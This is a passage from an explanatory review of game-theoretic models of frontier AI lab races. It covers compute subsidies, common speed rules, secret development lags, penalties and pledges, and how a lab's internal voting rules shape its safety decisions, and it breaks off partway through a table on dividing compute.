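Governments can change the price of compute through taxes, subsidies and access to public computing centres. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study labs that buy compute and divide it between safety (S units) and performance (C units). Better performance improves a lab's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe:

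performance = B × C^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × S^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is, α and β how quickly extra compute improves results, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Substituting the first formula into the second gives odds proportional to S^α / C^(θβ). If compute becomes cheaper and the lab doubles both S and C, its odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so they improve if θ is below α/β and get worse if it is above.

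If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. For a lab that starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, doubling the compute raises that chance to about 83 percent at θ = 0.5 and lowers it to about 77 percent at θ = 1.5.

Labs could also respond by changing the balance between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues therefore computed the Nash equilibria for two identical labs and found the same threshold, with cheaper compute making the outcome safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when it is above. They checked this at many combinations of values but did not prove it. Nobody knows θ for future frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite early language models whose helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly with size as a case in which cheaper compute might help.

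A small subsidy for a single lab can be harmful because it often intensifies the race. A very large one can help, because the other labs can hardly compete and the favoured lab can shift its cheap compute from performance to safety. This works only if the prize for winning is fixed. A lab that profits from better performance even without a rival would still have a reason to keep improving it.

Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy for the more careful lab reliably improves safety only if one lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the careful lab differs only in expecting more harm to itself from a disaster, subsidising its less careful rival is often safer. The subsidy gives the less careful lab an advantage, so it can compete less hard, and the careful lab gives up less safety to catch up.

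### When a lab accepts a month of delay

None of these models estimates how large the effect of a race might be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate it with a model of several labs, each with its own supply of compute. The race begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Without a catastrophe, one lab wins a prize for commercial leadership, and every lab keeps some value of its own.

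Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each more dangerous stage, but it also means more months with dangerous models in use. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay. Hazard is cumulative, and a total of 0.12 corresponds to about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. A V of 1 percent means a month of delay removes 0.01 from the total. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative because delay would only add risk.

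Consider one of N identical labs that could arrive a month later than planned.

1. The lab causes only 1/N of the total hazard, so its delay removes V/N.
2. Everything it hopes to earn comes a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
3. Its chance of winning the prize falls. Let k be the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start matters. When all labs are level, a month's delay lowers one lab's chance by k(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of everything the lab expects to earn, this costs k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

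The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a contest sensitivity of 7.5 percent a month and a prize share of one half. The right-hand side is then 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month. At this sensitivity, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

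A common rule, one that binds every lab, delays them all together. It removes all of V, and no lab falls behind another, so the only loss is r. The industry as a whole would therefore accept another month of delay whenever V is at least 0.25 percent, while a racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high.

In Gan's main case V shrinks as research slows, so labs that demand less from a month of delay end up going much more slowly:

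| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

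With a research share of 0.06 percent, progress is close to a standstill at first. The race still ends because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months each lab has almost 3,000 times as much compute as at the start. Most of the benefit of the common rule comes from a delay of more than four years. A rule that allowed only one year of delay would leave the risk at 47 percent.

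The common rule may also differ from what the public would want, because Gan chooses the pace that maximises the labs' joint value, which excludes everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

### More safety research in a race that continues

A government might find it easier to require more safety research than to limit speed. Gan tests such a requirement by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but it falls to 4.1 percent if a common rule also sets the pace. Without that rule, the risk stays higher partly because labs speed up once research is safer, from 50 to 75 percent of their compute.

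Most of the remaining risk comes from the race that was already under way, not from the speed-up. With research held at 50 percent, Gan's formulas give a risk of about 46 percent, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement.

Even that 25 percent may be too high. In the model, labs spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on capability research, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because the model does not count revenue during the race. A real lab that needs customers to pay for its chips could not speed up as much.

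### One lab's restraint

Unilateral restraint means that one lab slows down or spends more on safety while its rivals remain free to choose. Gan compares it with a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk under a common rule | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
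| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one of the three labs slows almost to a stop, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, because having only each other to beat slightly lowers the reward for a head start. But with a smaller prize, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

In Gan's model, a speed limit that one lab adopts alone achieves only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. An agreement that lets each lab choose its own speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, does not change the condition under which a lab would accept a month of delay.

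### Where Gan's numbers come from

The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The same example includes a regime in which outside assessors estimate each lab's risk and the government caps it. The group estimates that this would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how much a month of safety research helps.

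Gan assumed the other inputs, including the prize share, the discount rate, the growth of compute and the 50 percent that racing labs spend on capability research. Gan picked the contest sensitivity that would make three labs choose that 50 percent. The figure of 8.3 percent a month therefore follows from the assumed speed and danger of the race, and nobody has measured how strongly actual labs respond to a head start.

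Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay if V is at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the threshold under the common rule. The common rule still lowers the risk, from 25 to 3.8 percent, but this is a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

If the danger at full speed is lower still, below about 12 percent, labs would race even without a prize. A month of delay would be worth so little that they would use more than half their compute for capability research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed. The 50 percent research share also cannot be an equilibrium if the race lasts less than about 13 months.

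It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize, because the answer depends on the order of the calculation. Racing labs differ from labs under a common rule in two ways: they compete for the prize, and each ignores the share of the hazard that falls on the others. In the main case, removing both differences lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 points. If the competition is removed first, the risk falls to 12 percent, so competition seems to explain 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it causes, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the competition then explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent.

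Made separately, the two changes would remove 63 and 42 points, more in total than the 69 available. They overlap because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent. In the 25 percent case, competition explains 69 percent if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if second, or 44 percent on average. None of these percentages is the true share. For policy, it matters more that either change alone would slow the labs a great deal.

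A windfall clause would weaken the competition for the prize. In Gan's main case, cutting the prize share from one half to one quarter lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent. Open publication would weaken the competition further. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard its research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing late, or keeping some research private, would restore part of the race. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could also use the findings.

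### What each model predicts

The table shows which way safety is predicted to move, and a dash means there is no clear prediction. In the column for Armstrong and colleagues, the entries on a legal minimum, one lab's promise and help for one lab apply their model to policies they did not study. The entry on sharing the prize comes from Bova and colleagues.

| Policy change | Armstrong and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Jensen and colleagues | Gan |
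|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labs enter the race | Down in most cases | Down | – | Down |
| Every lab must do more for safety | Up | – | – | Up, though labs speed up |
| A common rule limits every lab's speed | – | – | – | Up |
| One lab promises more caution | Down if the leader promises a little, up if it promises a lot | Up | – | Up, but much less than under a common rule |
| Labs share the prize | Up | – | – | Up |
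| Compute or other resources become more plentiful for every lab | – | Up with few firms, down with many | Up if θ is below α/β, otherwise down | – |
| The government helps one lab | Up if it helps the leader, down if it helps the follower | – | Up if the help is very large, otherwise mixed | – |
| Labs learn each other's capabilities | Up or down | – | – | – |
| Labs publish all capability findings at once | – | – | – | Up |
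| The government starts a safety-first project | – | Up in some cases | – | – |

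## Why the same rule can lead to racing or restraint

The models above usually give one prediction for each policy. But a game can have several equilibria, and then two industries with identical labs, preferences and rules can behave in opposite ways. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, shows how this can happen when labs watch and respond to each other, which they cannot do in races where each lab chooses only once.

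### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, both face the same hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model covers only the firms' speed, not how much they choose to spend on safety.

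A firm's profit grows with its own capability A and shrinks with its rival's capability A′:

profit = e^(αA − βA′), with α larger than β

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where both firms stand:

- Two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g.
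- If two level firms are slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races to catch up. The firm ahead may wait for it, either immediately or after racing for a while, but if safety is too far behind it never waits.

### Three ranges of hazard

Suppose α = 0.08, β = 0.04 and g = 0.5, the hazard is a constant h per year everywhere above the threshold, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. If both firms race, each gains 8 percent a year from its own progress and loses 4 percent from its rival's, so profits grow by 4 percent. If both pace, profits grow by 2 percent. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth

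pacing: 1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

racing: 1 / (0.10 − 0.04 + h)

Racing is worth less than pacing once h exceeds 0.02. At a hazard of 3 percent, for example, it is worth 11.1.

This comparison shows only that both firms would rather pace together than race together. Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by speeding up alone. Here the rival sees the change immediately and can respond by racing, so the firm that speeds up never gets ahead and ends up with the 11.1 of a joint race. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever h is at least 2 percent, but this result depends on the rival responding immediately.

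Racing and restraint can both be equilibria at the same annual hazard, h. A racing firm moves away from the threshold by half a unit a year, so holding back one unit of capability avoids up to two years of hazard, or 2h. If both firms hold back, each loses about 4 percent of its profit, so restraint is worthwhile when 2h is more than 4 percent. If the leading firm holds back while its rival keeps racing, the leader loses about 8 percent, so restraint is worthwhile only when 2h is more than 8 percent.

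| Hazard per year | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing |
| 2% to 4% | Both |
| Above 4% | Pacing |

In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries and likewise gives the leading country two thresholds for pausing, one if its rival pauses and another if its rival races.

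Whether firms race or pause also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 3 percent, two level firms that are above the threshold will pause only if they are within about 1.3 units of it. If they race from the threshold, they pass that limit after about 2.6 years. From then on, each would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up, so an agreement that could have worked in the first year would fail in the fourth.

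Fudenberg and Koh find that if α is large enough, there are equilibria in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold. Both firms then earn more than they would by pacing, but they run some risk of disaster.

### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both boundaries, to 1 and 2 percent. At a hazard of 3 percent, this removes the racing equilibrium. At 1.5 percent, where only racing was possible before, the firms may now either race or pace. If the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress may not remove the racing equilibrium even when g is close to 1.

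Lowering the hazard can make disaster more likely if it leads firms to race. Suppose two firms are pacing when the hazard is 3 percent a year, and the government improves its emergency response so that the hazard falls to 1.5 percent. Racing is then the only equilibrium. The firms faced no danger while they stayed at the threshold, but if they race for ten years, the probability of disaster is about 14 percent. Making disasters less damaging could have the same effect as making them rarer, if firms kept part of their profits after a disaster.

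Firms' patience affects whether they race only when the hazard rises with distance. If the hazard rises by 0.4 percentage points per unit of distance, firms with a discount rate of 10 percent value racing as much as they would under a constant hazard of about 2.1 percent. That is just high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium. For less patient firms, with a discount rate of 20 percent, the equivalent constant hazard is only 1.1 percent, so they race. Pressure from investors for quick returns could therefore end restraint even if the law and the technology stayed the same.

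### When rivals cannot see internal models

Labs do not see each other's progress immediately. Models might be available inside a lab several months before release, according to the forum post *Model access for third parties*. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly races for L years builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps this lead if both then race. How long a lag pacing can survive depends on what the lead is worth. The table keeps α − β at 0.04, so the joint gain from pacing is the same in every row, and sets the hazard at 3 percent:

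| α | β | Hazards at which both strategies are equilibria without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 2% to 4% | 8.2 years |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 2% to 10% | 1.6 years |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 2% to 25% | 0.5 years |

In the last row, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead of half a unit and profits about 26 percent higher than in a level race. Cheating is then worth 13.9, compared with 12.5 for pacing. If a transparency rule cut the lag to three months, cheating would be worth only 11.8, and pacing would become an equilibrium. A rule that cut the lag from two years to nine months would not change the outcome, because cheating would still be worth more than pacing.

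Transparency also does not affect whether pacing is possible when the hazard is below 2 percent, because both firms then prefer to race, or when the hazard is high enough to sustain pacing at any lag. It never guarantees pacing, because with any lag, racing from a level start remains a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that slows down alone cannot reduce it.

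In Armstrong and colleagues' model, making capabilities public could increase the danger because the leader could see how close its rival was. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it only helps, because a firm that expects its rival to respond has less to gain from cheating. Which effect is stronger for actual labs probably depends on whether they can change course after seeing a rival's results. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay before rivals learn of those results. But they don't consider that labs could use hidden models to speed up research, which would make secrecy more valuable.

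The lag that a pause can tolerate may also shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that pause while their compute keeps growing, so the later a secret restart begins, the faster it would reach the frontier. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the follower could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause but in under 6 after two years. Cooperation is possible until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. This suggests that a transparency rule that is strict enough today may need to become stricter.

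### Firms that copy each other

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can work out the consequences of every strategy. In evolutionary models, firms instead copy others that earn more and occasionally try something at random. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to firms that race in pairs for a prize. An unsafe firm skips precautions and moves s times as fast as a safe one, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

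Take s = 1.5, a 75 percent risk of disaster and a prize of 200, which the firms split if they finish together. The model measures payoffs per unit of time, so finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. In a short race, where the prize outweighs any revenue along the way, a firm can expect roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 100 | 0 |
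| Firm is unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

Both firms being safe is an equilibrium, since a firm that switched would get 75 instead of 100. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium too, since a firm that switched would get nothing. If half of all firms are safe, a safe firm earns 50 on average and an unsafe one about 56, so unsafe behaviour spreads. Safety spreads only once more than 60 percent of firms are safe, and this tipping point falls as the risk rises:

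| Risk of disaster for an unsafe firm | Share of safe firms above which safety spreads |
|---|---|
| 60% | Safety never spreads |
| 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 18% |

Random experiments by firms can push the industry past the tipping point in either direction. In the long run, the industry is mostly safe if the tipping point is below one half, which requires a risk above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, the firms would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour prevails. Below 33 percent, the firms earn more if all skip the precautions. This counts only the firms' own payoffs, so it does not follow that the public would want them to skip precautions.

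In longer races, revenue earned along the way matters more relative to the final prize. A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million. *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (The Next Web, 2022), an article by three of the researchers, recommends regulating short "sprints" first because careful firms always lose them. It also warns that the same rules could hold back "marathons". To follow this advice, a regulator would have to know in advance how long a race will last, and labs themselves disagree about this.

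### Penalties, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues model safe firms that can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. Doing so also slows the safe firm. If each penalty reduces both firms' speed by 1, firms that punish do better than unsafe ones once the risk exceeds about 60 percent. Without penalties, the risk must exceed 78 percent before safe firms do better. With these penalties and a risk of 75 percent, unsafe firms make up about a third of the population in the long run.

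Penalties can also be too effective. Suppose punishing an unsafe rival slows the safe firm by only 0.3, to 0.7, while the rival drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and loses the race. Firms that punish then do better than unsafe ones at any level of risk, including 25 percent, where the firms would jointly earn more without the precautions. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. But if a disaster would also harm outsiders, precautions could be worthwhile at a lower risk than the firms' payoffs suggest.

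Rewards, which speed up a safe rival, avoid this problem but usually do less to reduce unsafe behaviour. With rewards as large as the penalties above, about 90 percent of firms were still unsafe at a risk of 75 percent. Rewards did better than penalties only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the other firm much more. Firms that reward others also tend to disappear, because a safe firm earns more if it accepts rewards without giving any. A government that wanted to use rewards would probably have to pay for them itself.

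Another option is to penalise only firms that promise to be safe and then break that promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of firms that can make this promise to each other before they race. Many firms in the model are safe only if the other firm also promises. An unsafe firm that refuses therefore can't take advantage of them, and in the example above it would get 37.5 instead of 75. The scheme reduces unsafe behaviour in much of the dilemma zone and leaves firms free to skip precautions when the risk is low.

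Whether firms keep a safety agreement depends on the penalty for breaking it. When punishment is inefficient, some firms agree to be safe and cheat anyway. Labs' voluntary commitments provide at most the agreement without the penalty, because no law enforces them. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also points out that these models mostly describe winner-takes-all races. They may therefore exaggerate the pressure on labs that can share a market.

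### Users who check

The discussion so far has assumed that penalties are reliably enforced, but a regulator may prefer to save money. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who receive funding when people use AI and have to pay for enforcement. If users cannot tell a strict regulator from a lax one, both receive the same funding, so the lax one does better by avoiding the cost of enforcement, and enforcement disappears. Larger fines do not help because no regulator imposes them.

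Users can give regulators a reason to enforce the rules by adopting AI only when the regulator has a good record, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. In the simulations, this produces safe AI and widespread use when enforcement costs 0.5 and funding is worth 4, but not when enforcement costs 5. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can instead lead to a cycle. Enforcement makes developers safe, regulators then have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns until enforcement is worthwhile again. The same law could therefore work well in one year and fail in another.

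Users may also check the AI themselves. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) find in *Trust or Check?* that if users stop checking altogether, developers stay safe only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. In their simulations with a penalty of a fifth of that cost, the outcome depends on how much checking costs. When checking is cheap, developers are safe. At an intermediate cost, users relax their checks once products are safe, developers take advantage, and users start checking again. When checking is expensive, developers become unsafe and users give up on the technology.

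These findings apply to everyday failures that users can notice and avoid. They are less reassuring about a catastrophe, since users could not switch to another product afterwards, and the victims might never have used the product.

### What a regulator can predict

When there are several equilibria, a regulator can often predict which outcomes a rule makes possible or impossible, but not which of the possible ones will occur, because that depends on what the labs expect of each other. A rule that removes the racing equilibrium therefore has a more predictable effect than one that adds a pacing equilibrium.

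The race with a 75 percent risk shows how. A lab that thinks its rival will be safe with probability x expects 100x from being safe and 37.5 + 37.5x from being unsafe, so it chooses safety if x is above 60 percent. A certain fine of 10 for unsafe development lowers this to 44 percent. The same fine then affects three pairs of labs differently:

| Each lab's estimate that its rival will be safe | Without the fine | With the fine |
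|---|---|---|
| 30% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | Safe | Safe |

Only a fine above 37.5 makes safety the better choice whatever the lab expects. Below that level, even a regulator who knows the labs' costs and profits exactly could predict the wrong result.

A rule can also work by changing expectations. If a public inspection or a common starting date raised the estimate in the first row from 30 to 50 percent, the fine of 10 would be enough. Past conduct probably matters too, since players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tended to copy their rival's previous choice. One visible violation could therefore undo restraint even if the fine and its enforcement stayed the same.

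Expectations can also outlast the rule that created them. Suppose the labs in the second row comply for a few years, and each comes to believe there is a 70 percent chance that the other will be safe. If the government then abolishes the fine, both stay safe, because 70 percent is above the 60 percent they need without it. A researcher who looked only at the repeal would wrongly conclude that the fine had no effect.

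## How a lab's internal decision procedure changes its response

The race models treat each lab as one player with one set of preferences. An actual lab needs a rule, such as unanimity or majority vote, to turn several people's views into one decision. Changing that rule can change what the lab does even if no one's preferences change.

### How many people have to approve

Suppose two reviewers each approve a proposed release half the time, independently of each other. If both have to approve, the release goes ahead 25 percent of the time. If one approval is enough, it goes ahead 75 percent of the time, because it is blocked only when both reviewers refuse.

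*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations whose members sometimes mistakenly reject good projects or accept bad ones. It compares hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any member can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which can require any number of approvals between these extremes, and works out how many are best.

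For example, suppose three reviewers each approve 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones:

| Approvals needed | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 49% |
| Two | 90% | 10% |
| Three | 51% | 1% |

If half of all models are safe, requiring all three approvals is best for the lab once a dangerous release costs it more than four times what a safe release earns. Requiring two is best if the cost is somewhat lower. A law that raised the cost from three to five times what a safe release earns would therefore give the lab a reason to require three approvals instead of two. The lab would then release 1 percent of dangerous models instead of 10 percent, even with reviewers who were no stricter. It would also hold back almost half of its safe models.

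These figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same flawed test results, they will tend to be wrong together, and the extra approvals will add little protection.

### How unanimity makes a firm cautious

Economists usually give a firm a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the firm wants it, as if the firm were a person. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, derive such a function from the people inside the firm in three steps:

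1. They convert each member's utility u for a project into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Because people judge imperfectly, a member with a utility of 0 approves half the time, and a member with a utility of 2 approves about 88 percent of the time.
2. They combine these probabilities according to the aggregation rule. Under unanimity they multiply them.
3. They find the utility that would make a single person approve equally often. This is the organisation's utility.

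Two reviewers who each approve half the time each have a utility of 0. If both must approve, the organisation approves 25 percent of the time, the same rate as a single person with a utility of −1.1. If one approval is enough, it approves 75 percent of the time, which corresponds to a utility of +1.1. Marketing researchers had assumed that a group's utility is the average of its members' utilities, which here would be 0 under either rule.

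For members with utilities a and b, the formula under unanimity is

−log(e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−a−b))

When both members must approve a project, the organisation's utility is close to the smallest of a, b and a + b, where a and b are the members' own utilities. If both members rate a project at −3, the organisation's utility is about −6.1, but if both rate it at +3, it is only about 2.3. Unanimity therefore adds up the members' objections but not their enthusiasm. The reverse holds when one approval is enough.

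To show what this does to risk-taking, Csaszar and Eklund consider a gamble that gains or loses 10. One member's utility is 5 + x and the other's is −5 + 3x, where x is the outcome. Both members are risk neutral, so each regards an even gamble as worth exactly 0. Under unanimity, the organisation treats the same gamble as a certain loss of 2.5, and when one approval is enough, as a certain gain of 4.4. The table shows how likely a win must be before each would accept:

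| Who decides | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Either member's approval is enough | 11% |
| The bolder member alone | 25% |
| The more cautious member alone | 58% |
| Both members have to approve | 73% |

The 73 percent figure depends on how the organisation evaluates a gamble. Csaszar and Eklund derive the organisation's utility for a certain win and for a certain loss, then average the two. If the members instead vote on the gamble itself, unanimity requires about 58 percent, no more than the cautious member would require alone. A committee deciding whether to release a risky model votes on the gamble itself, so the calculation probably overstates the committee's caution. Unanimity would still make the committee more cautious than its members when they are close to indifferent, as with the two reviewers who approve half the time.

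Larger groups are more cautious still. Under unanimity, three such reviewers approve 12.5 percent of releases and five approve about 3 percent.

Reluctance to approve proposals makes a lab safer only if doing nothing is safe. If two managers each independently support half of all proposals for new safeguards and both have to agree, the lab adopts only a quarter of them. Requiring unanimity makes the default outcome more likely, which is usually delay for a release but may be last year's budget for safety spending.

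When members want opposite things, a unanimity rule gives compromise options the best chance, but members seldom agree even on those. In Csaszar and Eklund's example of a university department split between theorists and empiricists, candidates in the middle do best, yet succeed only about 20 percent of the time. A lab could get stuck in the same way if one executive wants tighter limits on access to a model and another wants looser ones.

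Rivals may also influence which procedure a firm adopts. Csaszar and Eklund model two firms that choose how much to produce when demand is uncertain. Firms that decide by unanimity produce less and earn more, while firms in which any member can approve produce the most. Csaszar and Eklund suggest that competition could push firms towards letting any member approve, despite the lower profits. The model covers output, not safety, but a lab that fears losing a race might cut the number of people who have to approve a release.

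### When a majority acts like one person

A committee that decides by majority can respond to a law just as a single decision-maker would. In the one-lab example, the best choice was s = qF/k, with k = 100 and a fine F of 400. Suppose three groups with one vote each agree on everything except q, the strictness of enforcement:

| | Estimate of q | Preferred s | Preferred s if the fine doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
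| Investors | 5% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Product managers | 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Safety staff | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |

The product managers win every vote, because the safety staff vote with them against anything below 0.4 and the investors vote with them against anything above it. When the fine doubles, the lab moves from 0.4 to 0.8, as it did when a single person with q = 10 percent made the decision.

This works because the preferences satisfy a condition called single crossing. This means the members can be ordered so that whenever one member prefers a safer option to a less safe one, everyone later in the order does too. Here the order is investors, product managers, then safety staff, because anyone who expects stricter enforcement gains more from each extra step of safety.

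Under single crossing, the favourite option of the median member, the one in the middle of the line, beats every other option in a majority vote. *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences* (Gans and Smart, 1996) showed that several conditions earlier economists had used to guarantee a stable majority all imply single crossing or are equivalent to it. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) proves that if each member reports a favourite and the group picks the median of those reports, nobody can gain by misreporting.

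Predicting the direction of a change then requires few details about the members. *Monotone Comparative Statics for Models of Politics* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2006) explains how to do this without assuming exact formulas. If a rule makes extra safety more attractive to every member, the members' median choice of safety level rises or stays the same.

A rule that affects only some members may have no effect. Suppose a warning from an insurer raises the investors' estimate of q from 5 to 9 percent. Their preferred s rises from 0.2 to 0.36, but the product managers' preference is still the middle one, so the lab stays at 0.4. If the estimate rises to 15 percent, the investors' preferred s becomes the middle one and the lab moves to 0.6. Political pressure on a lab's shareholders could therefore seem useless for a long time and then suddenly start to work.

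### When every budget can lose a vote

Now suppose the three groups vote on a low, medium or high safety budget, and rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Low | Medium | High |
| Product managers | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety staff | High | Low | Medium |

The product managers might want enough safeguards to reassure business customers without giving up too many chips. The safety staff might rank the medium safety budget last because they think it would be enough to justify a launch but not to make the launch safe.

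Low beats medium by two votes to one, medium beats high, and high beats low. The preferences violate single crossing because the product managers and the safety staff would both have to come last in the ordering. Only the product managers prefer medium to low, and only the safety staff prefer high to medium. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

If the lab holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining budget, the order of the votes decides the outcome:

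| First vote | Budget chosen if members vote for what they prefer | Budget chosen if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Low against medium | High | Medium |
| Medium against high | Low | High |
| High against low | Medium | Low |

In the first row, investors who think ahead see that if low wins the first vote, it will lose to high in the second, so they vote for medium. Thinking ahead changes every result in the table, but the person who sets the agenda can still get any of the three budgets.

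Comparative statics fails here because there is no stable choice for a law to shift. Even if every member agrees that a law makes safety more valuable, their rankings might stay the same, and the safety budget could still fall because someone changed the order of the votes.

A better voting rule would not fully solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) summarises his three requirements for such a rule. The rule should work for any set of rankings, rank one option above another if everyone does, and compare two options only by how people rank those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one person's, meet all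 three requirements.

Practical voting rules therefore give up at least one requirement, and different rules can produce different winners from the same votes. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and each of three rules produces a different winner. The first rule gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, the second repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, and the third settles the cycle in majority preferences by ignoring the narrowest majority.

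Cycles become harder to avoid when options differ in more than one respect, such as the size of the safety budget and the release date. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, unless one option beats all others, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from any option to any other. Sharing out compute gives a simple illustration. Suppose three teams vote on how to divide it, and each wants as much as possible for itself:

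| Proposal | Team A | Team B | Team C | Teams in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 33% | 34% | – |
| First vote | 0% | 49% | 51% | B and C |
| Second vote | 50% | 50% | 0% | A and B |
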